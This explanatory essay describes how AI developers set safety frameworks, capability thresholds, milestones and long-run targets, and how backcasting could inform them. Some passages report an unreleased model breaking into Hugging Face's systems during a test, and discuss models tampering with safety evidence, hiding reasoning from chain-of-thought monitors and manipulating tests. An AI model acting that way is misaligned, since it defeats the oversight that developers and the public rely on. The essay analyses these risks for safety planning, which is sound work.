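# How AI developers set long-run safety targets and milestones

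## What AI developers plan for and the documents they write

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which make the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Meta, Microsoft and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in China, also train large general-purpose models. Since 2023, several of these companies have published plans, called safety frameworks, in case their own models become dangerous on a very large scale. In its framework, a company names the model abilities that would concern it, the protections it would then want and the people who would decide whether to continue.

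### The risks

The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks. Companies handle everyday harms such as fraud, bias or bad advice under other rules. Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), defines "catastrophic risk" as the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as threats to human existence or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems".

The frameworks of all three leading companies cover biological and chemical weapons. Few people have the knowledge to make such weapons, and a model that supplies it removes that obstacle. Anthropic separates known weapons from new ones. For known weapons, it worries about a model that significantly helps someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. For new weapons, it worries about a model that lets a well-funded team succeed without recruiting world-leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a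 few hundred. It sets the threshold for new weapons at damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

Companies disagree more about cyberattacks. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help criminals or states break into systems that many people depend on. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, note that the company gave no reason, and guess that it no longer expected such attacks to reach catastrophic scale. By contrast, cybersecurity is one of three areas of ability that OpenAI tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), along with biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI believed a model in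 development, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its framework.

Another danger is that a model acts against its makers' intent, which researchers call misalignment. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line, and training can leave tendencies that nobody chose. For now Anthropic worries mostly about models that AI companies themselves rely on, since such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that staff use to judge its safety. Some of this has already happened. The breach in Constantin's title occurred during a test, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

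Companies have a less direct reason to worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much or all of the work of developing better AI systems. Anthropic argues that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly, before anyone has prepared for them. This risk is hard to separate from misalignment, and Google DeepMind merged the two in its framework in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Some companies also list other risks. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties, covers the harmful manipulation of people.

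### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Computers adjust the weights over weeks or months until the model predicts text well, and further training then rewards good answers and completed tasks. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the frameworks cover theft as well as misuse by customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's development and release into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, staff train and test the model inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, because they cannot yet rely on it to behave as they intend. During internal deployment, employees use it for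 real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI regards that step as a large change in risk. Before external deployment, which is release to the public, the company runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models and publishes the results for its frontier models in a document called a system card.

So a model can do damage before any customer has seen it, and a plan that starts at release starts too late.

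Safeguards also have a lead time, which is the time a company needs to build and test them once it recognises the need. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse give some idea of its length. These filters are classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, already called for stricter protections once models became capable enough. In October 2024, the company's teams were still developing the filters, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). The filters went live in May 2025, seven months later and twenty months after the first policy.

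Measuring the danger can be slow too. Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of a rewritten policy, said it had supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models help with biological work. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that waits for proof of danger before it starts building protections will therefore have to hold back a finished model or run it unprotected while it builds them. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could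 catch up.

### The parts of a safety plan

A safety plan has five parts: a long-run target, capability thresholds, milestones, a decision to proceed and rules for revision. For comparison, suppose a company is building a dam above a town, and the river has begun to fill the valley before the wall is finished.

The long-run target is the state of safety that the company wants to reach or keep. For the dam, it might be that the townspeople face no greater risk of flooding than before it was built. Anthropic's target is an industry in which catastrophic risks stay "reliably low" while AI advances rapidly. The company adds that it cannot bring this about alone, just as one sound dam cannot protect the town from the dams other companies have built upstream.

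AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability, and commit to having specific protections in place before a model reaches each one. Anthropic calls these if-then commitments. Model ability is hard to measure, though, and Anthropic has had models that clearly came near a threshold without its staff being able to tell whether they had crossed it.

A milestone sets a date for completing a piece of safety work, and a roadmap is a published list of dated milestones. For example, an entry from February 2026 in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* concerns the company's chemical and biological filters. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around its filters, and it wanted an internal method that found at least as many serious weaknesses in these as all of those outsiders combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic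 says its roadmap goals are public aims against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. It publishes more detailed dated goals than any other developer, so most of what outsiders can check about milestones concerns Anthropic.

At each capability threshold, someone has to decide whether the company may continue developing more capable models. Who decides matters a good deal, because the company loses money for every month it pauses. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, normally make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group can review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

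Test results may show that safeguards are weaker than developers thought, or that capabilities are advancing faster than forecast. Developers then have to change their thresholds, deadlines or safeguards. Rules for revision set out in advance who may make these changes and, ideally, on what evidence. Without such rules, a company under pressure can simply raise its thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with the power to appoint directors.

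Developers have not adopted all five parts equally. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks and listed their shared elements in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The list includes capability thresholds, oversight, regular updating and conditions for halting development, but not dated milestones.

### How the documents came about

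METR also proposed the original idea, in 2023. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September that year. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of the Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". Google DeepMind was third, presenting its version on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

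The practice spread well beyond these companies four days later, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the governments of South Korea and the United Kingdom. The signatories included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set out the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

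Companies did publish documents in response to the Paris deadline. OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on its summit promises. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its framework and called the Seoul commitments an important step. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that same month, and xAI released a draft. Williams and Freund count twelve companies with a framework by March 2026, including those above, Nvidia, Cohere, the South Korean company Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published its own risk framework in July 2025.

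The three oldest frameworks have all changed since, at very different speeds. Anthropic has issued nine versions, five of them in 2026, including a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 as current on its policy page, last updated on 2 December. Google DeepMind lists four versions, the latest being its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has published two versions. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting its framework because most of it dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building.

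| Company | Framework | First version | Latest numbered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025); rewrite announced 18 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

Companies write other documents to show how they have applied the rules in their frameworks. A system card accompanies a particular model. A risk report covers a company's models together and explains why the company considers going ahead justified. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months. The misalignment chapter of its August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and then lists ways the claims could be wrong.

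A safety case is a more demanding document that sets out a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long experience with the method. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

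All of these documents began as voluntary, and Anthropic still calls its policy a "voluntary framework". California, New York and the European Union have since made part of the content compulsory, so large developers must now write and publish some account of how they manage catastrophic risk. Companies tend to meet these duties in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework in May while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including its practices that go further than the law. Anything in a framework that goes beyond legal requirements remains a voluntary commitment that the company can rewrite.

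## How a company chooses its long-run safety target

A long-run target defines how much safety work is enough. Developers have expressed theirs as a mission, a technical problem to solve by a certain date, a ceiling on risk, or a standard their safety arguments must meet. Some are much easier to check than others.

### Missions

OpenAI has the best-known mission. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. OpenAI would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build beneficial AGI.

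It is hard to say what would count as OpenAI failing at its mission. The company's Charter is more specific about rivals. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI would still decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeats the mission but not the promise about rivals. He instead expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and other developers until they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems, and only then proceed.

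Companies can also change a mission quietly. Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from its statement about benefiting humanity. Ebrahim told Fortune (2026) that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

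### Superalignment: a problem to solve by a date

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans. The usual training methods depend on people judging what a model does, and OpenAI expected them to fail once models became too clever for people to supervise. Because it did not know how fast AI would advance, OpenAI chose to work on aligning superintelligence, a harder target than aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI).

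The plan was to have AI do most of the research. The team would first build an automated alignment researcher, a model roughly as good at alignment research as a human, and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. To train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems. It would then automatically search the model for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

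OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It said the effort would succeed if its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community. These details made the target easier to check than most safety targets set since.

The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, OpenAI's then chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. The company disbanded the team and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) interviewed half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said that it never received close to 20%. It got a far smaller share of a budget that OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. The team did publish experiments in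 which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. But another said the shortage had been there from the start.

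The pledge was also loosely worded. One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year followed by a very large share in the final year. OpenAI could therefore have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be on course. If OpenAI had set a figure for each quarter, the shortfall would have been clear within months.

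After the resignations, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would put more effort into testing the models it was developing and less into theories of how to make later, more powerful ones safe.

### What OpenAI aims for now

OpenAI still wants to automate the research, but its target date is now for a different goal. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from the same month, includes the automated researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. OpenAI would then work with the system on alignment and find ways for people to stay involved as AI improves itself.

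OpenAI has set a date for its automated researcher but not for its alignment goals. In 2023, it planned to automate alignment research. The system it now plans would advance AI in general as well as work on alignment, so capabilities could arrive on schedule while alignment fell behind. To address this risk, OpenAI will hold back further scaling when it needs to, according to Pachocki (2026) in *An Alien Mind*. The alignment team's aim is open-ended. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes the team's work as ensuring that increasingly capable systems "reliably follow human intent" and remain controllable.

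Pachocki gives the fullest account of what OpenAI means by alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do the task people set it. Value alignment is whether it keeps to broad principles in situations its training never covered, even when it believes nobody is supervising it. Value alignment is the long-run aim, and it is difficult to check. OpenAI's main method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models can do much more without writing their reasoning down. Ten months before the Superalignment deadline, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

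On 30 November 2026, OpenAI added another aim when Altman and Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. OpenAI's 2023 plan had no such limit, and the company then hoped to align systems however far ahead of people they were.

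### Anthropic: from acceptable risk to a strong argument

Anthropic began with a limit on risk. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It gave no figure for "acceptable". In practice, a risk was acceptable once the model had the protections the policy listed for its level of ability. At the threshold for known weapons, which models had nearly reached, a model needed filters that withstood persistent misuse and strong security against thieves other than governments. The policy left the protections for the next level of weapons ability to "a future update", so the limit was still undefined for the more dangerous models that might follow.

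OpenAI sets a similar ceiling in its Preparedness Framework, which says that it will not deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The same objection could apply to Anthropic's term "acceptable".

By version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic had replaced the ceiling with a standard that a frontier developer "should make a strong argument" at each capability threshold that particular harms will not follow. For known biological and chemical weapons, the developer should argue that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For more capable models, the argument should also cover well-funded groups. Once AI can automate research,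 the argument should cover teams backed by leading states and the developer's own staff, including the chief executive.

A developer can meet this standard in any way that works. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. The change had a precedent in version 2.2, which called for an "affirmative case" on misalignment once a model could do the work of a junior researcher at the company.

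The scope of the target changed more. Anthropic recommends the strong argument to the whole industry but no longer promises to meet it alone, because a lone pause might let the least careful developers set the pace. Its own plans are sometimes much more modest than its recommendations. For new kinds of weapon, it recommends that the industry have security that could withstand most attacks by leading state hackers, while it plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and advise policymakers about the threat. Anthropic binds itself to the industry standard only if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close. In that case, it will delay until it has the strong argument or loses its lead.

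If a safety target is a standard of argument, someone has to judge whether the arguments meet it. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and says that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic mostly judges its own arguments. OpenAI's 2023 test was stricter in this respect, because the team had to persuade researchers outside the company.

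### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind sets a limit on risk and requires an argument that a model stays within it. In the third version of its framework, published in September 2025, the company said that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds. The case has to show that the risks are at "manageable levels". In the previous version, from February 2025, the company had presented some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless other developers adopted them too. Anthropic adopted a similar position a year later.

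As its ceiling on risk, Microsoft promised in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 to pause development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate. It also has a broader aim, which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described in November 2025 when he called for a "humanist superintelligence", very advanced AI that always serves people and works within set limits. OpenAI proposed limits a year later. Neither company's framework defines "manageable" or "sufficiently" numerically.

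### Absolute and marginal risk

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on what a company compares it with. The company can consider absolute risk, which is the risk its models pose whatever other developers do, or marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose.

A company's marginal risk can be close to zero even when the total risk is high. Suppose ten companies sell equally capable models, any of which would give a terrorist the same help, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 each year. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, and the chance is still 1 in 100. Each company can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about zero, even though the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is almost 10%.

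Suppose ten companies offer similarly dangerous models. Each model adds little risk beyond what the other nine already pose, so every company meets a target of low marginal risk even though the public is in serious danger. None meets a target of low absolute risk, but any of them could do so by withdrawing its model, which would leave the public no safer. A company with many competitors will naturally find marginal risk the more reasonable measure.

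A marginal target also depends on the baseline. A company that compares each new model with its rivals' latest ones can accept a little more risk every time any company releases a model. Anthropic has avoided this in its threshold for new weapons, which compares a model's help with what a team could do if the best AI models available were, for example, those of 2023.

Companies now use both absolute and marginal measures of risk. Anthropic requires its risk reports to include the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and to make clear when that risk is significant even if the company's marginal contribution is small. If the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead when the industry's absolute risk is high, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public. In its assessments, Microsoft considers how much a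 model helps people beyond the tools they can already get.

AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, would announce the adjustment publicly, and would check that overall risk did not meaningfully increase. The last condition is a marginal test, which all ten companies in the example would pass.

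Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company can reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which it did not exist, by developing safety methods and practices that other companies then copy. By this measure, a company can succeed even if its own models add risk, as long as its influence on other companies reduces risk by more. Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence but also speeds up the whole field. I doubt anyone could check whether Anthropic has met this target, because nobody can observe the world without Anthropic.

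### Numerical limits

Some other dangerous industries put figures on acceptable risk. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that people living near a nuclear plant should have a risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of their risk of being killed by all other accidents. Engineers work with more practical limits, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of severe damage to the reactor core.

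Aviation regulators based their limit on past accident rates. Large aircraft had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators required new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million flight hours for all such failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it and divided the limit among those failures, so each has to be rarer than about 1 in a billion flight hours.

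*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies should set limits on risk. A company might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Such a limit defines how much risk is too much, while a capability threshold only describes what a model can do.

A company could turn a yearly limit into a requirement on one model in much the same way as the aviation regulators did. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk by single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Take that as the harm, and suppose that a company accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its models cause it. (This figure and those that follow are invented.)

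The company first divides the limit equally among four threats, which leaves 1 in 4,000 for biological weapons. It has five models in service, so the limit for each model is 1 in 20,000. Adding up the shares is accurate enough when the probabilities are so small. The company then estimates how likely one model would be to cause a biological disaster without safeguards. If the answer is 1 in 200 per year, the safeguards must cut the risk by a factor of 100, which means preventing 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In general, the share they must prevent is 1 − (the model's limit ÷ its risk without safeguards).

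| Yearly risk from the model without safeguards | Share of attacks the safeguards must prevent |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 200 | 99% |
| 1 in 20 | 99.9% |

The requirement is only as accurate as the estimate of risk without safeguards. Experts could easily disagree about that estimate by a factor of ten in either direction, so the safeguards could be allowed to let through anything from one attack in ten to one in a thousand. The choice between absolute and marginal risk matters just as much. If nine out of ten attackers could get the same help from a rival's model, the 1-in-200 risk becomes a marginal risk of 1 in 2,000, and safeguards that stop 90% of attacks would be enough.

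The main objection to numerical limits is that nobody can yet estimate AI risk well enough to use them. AI developers have no record of catastrophes comparable to the data aircraft engineers have from many millions of flight hours, and attackers adapt to each new safeguard. Anthropic also expects that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. A precise figure could therefore give false confidence, or a company under pressure could pick whichever estimate let it go ahead.

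Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept much of this. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on the thresholds when they make decisions. They also think that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately set the limits. Their advice to companies seems right to me. A company that calls a risk acceptable has already made some judgement about its size, and if it gave a number, other people could at least see that judgement and dispute it.

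### Planning without knowing how hard alignment is

Researchers disagree widely about how difficult alignment will be, and a target that makes sense if alignment is easy may be reckless if it is hard. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic therefore planned for three levels of difficulty.

In the optimistic case, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and advanced AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through a failure of alignment. The main dangers are then misuse and the disruption AI brings to work and international politics, and a company could reasonably focus its safety effort on those.

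In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. The target is then to finish that work before models become too capable. OpenAI's Superalignment team was a bet on this case. The company called the problem tractable and gave itself four years to solve it.

In the pessimistic case, people cannot reliably control AI that is much more capable than they are, and nobody should build it. A safety team's job would then be to collect evidence that its methods cannot work, and to warn governments and the public in time to stop. OpenAI partly allowed for this in 2023, when it said it hoped its findings would help others "plan appropriately" if it could not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

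A company does not know how hard alignment will be, or whether it is possible, so it needs a target that works in every case. A deadline is a poor target because it assumes that the problem can be solved and that the company knows roughly how long that will take. A strong safety argument is a better target. If alignment is easy, the developer can make the argument without much trouble, and if alignment is impossible, the developer cannot honestly make it.

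Anthropic also asks for more evidence as models improve. At first, a developer may only need to show that a model cannot carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. Later, it will probably need evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, the developer must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

The pessimistic case remains a problem even for this standard, because a misaligned model might behave well in every test, and a company's argument could then convince everyone and still be wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring models and restricting their access as a second line of defence, so that even a misaligned model could do only limited harm. Anthropic warned in its 2023 essay that signs of the pessimistic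 case might be sudden and hard to spot, and said it should assume it might be in that case until it had enough evidence that it was not.

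## Working backwards from the target: backcasting and the companies' plans

A company that has chosen a long-run target still has to decide what to do this year. It can start from the target, ask what must be in place just before it, and work backwards until it reaches a step that people can begin now. Futures researchers call this backcasting. They developed it for energy policy in the 1970s and have since used it mostly for environmental problems. Some plans by AI developers and their staff follow a similar order, and comparing them with the original method helps show what they lack.

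### From energy forecasts to backcasting

Energy planners in the 1970s usually forecast demand by extending past trends. They projected fast growth and recommended large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to meet it. Suppose a country's electricity use has grown by 7% a year (an invented figure). At that rate it doubles in about ten years, so the planners recommend twice as many power stations. Once the stations exist, their owners want to sell the electricity, and demand may well grow as forecast. The planners never consider whether the country could live well on less electricity.

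Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, proposed the reverse order in 1976. According to *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007), Lovins argued that future energy demand depends mainly on the policies governments choose now, so planners should describe one or more desirable futures, such as a country that needs little energy and gets it from renewable sources, and then work back to the policies that would lead there. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method backcasting in 1982 and divided it into steps. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) extended it to environmental and development problems over the next 20 to 100 years.

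Robinson's method has six steps:

1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Set the goals, targets and constraints that the future has to meet.
3. Describe the present system, including its flows of energy and materials.
4. Specify the outside conditions that the plan cannot change, such as population growth.
5. Construct a scenario, which describes a future that meets the goals and a path to it.
6. Analyse the economic, social and environmental effects, and revise the scenario if it proves impossible or harmful.

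Forecasters try to predict what will happen. Exploratory scenarios describe several very different possible futures, so that an organisation can check whether its strategy would survive each of them. The oil company Shell is well known for this kind of planning. Backcasting means working out how to reach a specific target. *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) reserves the term for targets that require a change in the structure of a system. According to the paper, ordinary planning is enough if existing trends already lead to the target.

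Researchers also combine these methods. The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson begin with a forecast and backcast only if it shows the target is out of reach on current trends. Kok et al. (2011) used backcasting with exploratory scenarios to study Europe's fresh water. A planner who works back from the same goal in several scenarios can see which steps are useful in all of them.

### When the method fits

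In 1996, another Swedish researcher, Karl Dreborg, described the problems that suit backcasting. They are complex and persistent and call for major change. Current trends are part of the problem, and markets do not solve it because the people who cause the harm do not pay for it. There must also be enough time to develop real alternatives.

AI safety meets all of these conditions except the last. Competition between developers is part of the problem, and most of the people at risk from a catastrophe have no say in how a company trains its models. But Kishita and colleagues consider 10 to 20 years a short horizon for backcasting, while Anthropic thinks AI could automate much of its own research from early 2027. A company with a year or two has to rely mostly on safeguards it has already begun to build.

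One version of the method, meant for companies, needs less detail about the future. Holmberg's *Backcasting* (1998) presents the approach of the Natural Step, a network of scientists and businesses. The approach starts from four principles that any sustainable future must satisfy. Quist summarizes them as using fewer resources, cutting emissions, protecting ecosystems, and sharing resources fairly and efficiently. A company compares its present activities with the principles, imagines a version of itself that would satisfy them, and looks for ways to get there. Ikea, the carpet maker Interface, and Scandic hotels have used the method.

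Principles are useful when nobody can predict what the future will look like, as with advanced AI. Anthropic's standard of a strong safety argument is similar to a principle, because a developer can meet it with any technology that works.

In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began to involve the people a plan would affect. These people often have knowledge that the planners lack, and many plans fail without their cooperation. Quist and his colleague Philip Vergragt turned this practice into a five-step framework in 2006. Participants define the problem, describe a desirable future, work back from it, agree on an agenda for action and then try to get it carried out. The participants should include companies, researchers, government and public interest groups. How much influence they should have is still disputed, and a workshop co-sponsored by PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency,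 found this to be a key difference between current approaches. PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* describes the workshop.

### A Dutch plan to replace meat

From 1993 to 1997, a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology ran Novel Protein Foods, a backcasting study of meat substitutes. TU Delft (2007) uses the study, which involved a wide range of interested groups, as a teaching example. The researchers followed the programme's own procedure, but their work fits Robinson's steps well.

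The purpose was to find a way to feed people sustainably in the long run. The programme had already calculated the improvement it needed, using a standard formula in which environmental impact equals population × wealth per person × impact per unit of wealth. It assumed world population would double and average wealth would increase fivefold, and it wanted to halve total impact. The impact of each unit of wealth therefore had to fall to 0.5 ÷ (2 × 5), or one twentieth of its former level. Senior people at the ministries involved and at some leading companies approved this "factor 20" before the individual studies began.

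For food, the researchers set a target of replacing 40% of meat with other protein foods. The present system consisted of meat, meat products and existing substitutes, with food companies as the most important players. The researchers treated population and wealth as outside conditions. They imagined a future in which meat was less central to people's diets and the new foods offered consumers some benefit of their own. Working back from that future, they identified a need for research on the foods and their acceptance, and for companies willing to develop them. They could analyse the effects with environmental assessments, economic analysis and studies of what consumers would accept.

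The last step matters because a team could achieve its target on time and still be far from the goal behind it. Even if the substitutes did no environmental damage, replacing 40% of meat would reduce the damage from meat by only 40%, which is less than a factor of two. The rest of the factor 20 would have to come from elsewhere, such as cleaner farming.

There is little evidence on whether backcasting studies change policy. When Quist began his research, nobody had systematically compared what became of them after five to ten years. He examined three Dutch studies: the one on meat, one on household food and one on combining farming with other uses of land. In all three, participants developed a vision and a list of actions, and came to see the problem differently. But some visions guided later work considerably more than others. The organisers of the household food study thought getting anyone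 to act on the results was so difficult that they left this step out of their method.

The meat study had some later influence. Its former project manager went on to chair the committee of Profetas, a research programme on protein foods, and the former head of the government programme was a member. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the backcasting, since people who spend years studying meat substitutes are likely to keep working on them anyway. Quist did not check whether the imagined futures, which would take 30 to 50 years, had come about.

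### Bowman's checklist

The closest thing to a backcast by an AI company employee is *The Checklist* (2024) by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic. It gives his best guess at what Anthropic or a similar company must achieve for the development of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman stresses that none of it is a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most people there would disagree with at least a few of its major points.

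Bowman divides the work into three stages according to what the best models can do. In the first, which he thought Anthropic was in when he wrote, models cannot yet replace people in every job that people can do remotely. In the second, they can, but are not yet far more capable than people. In the third, they are broadly superhuman.

He gives the third stage no tasks. He argues that events would by then be moving too fast for a company to recover from a major mistake, so it must finish the essential work before the second stage ends. By that point it must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or something almost as difficult, such as making sure that an AI system always lets people correct it.

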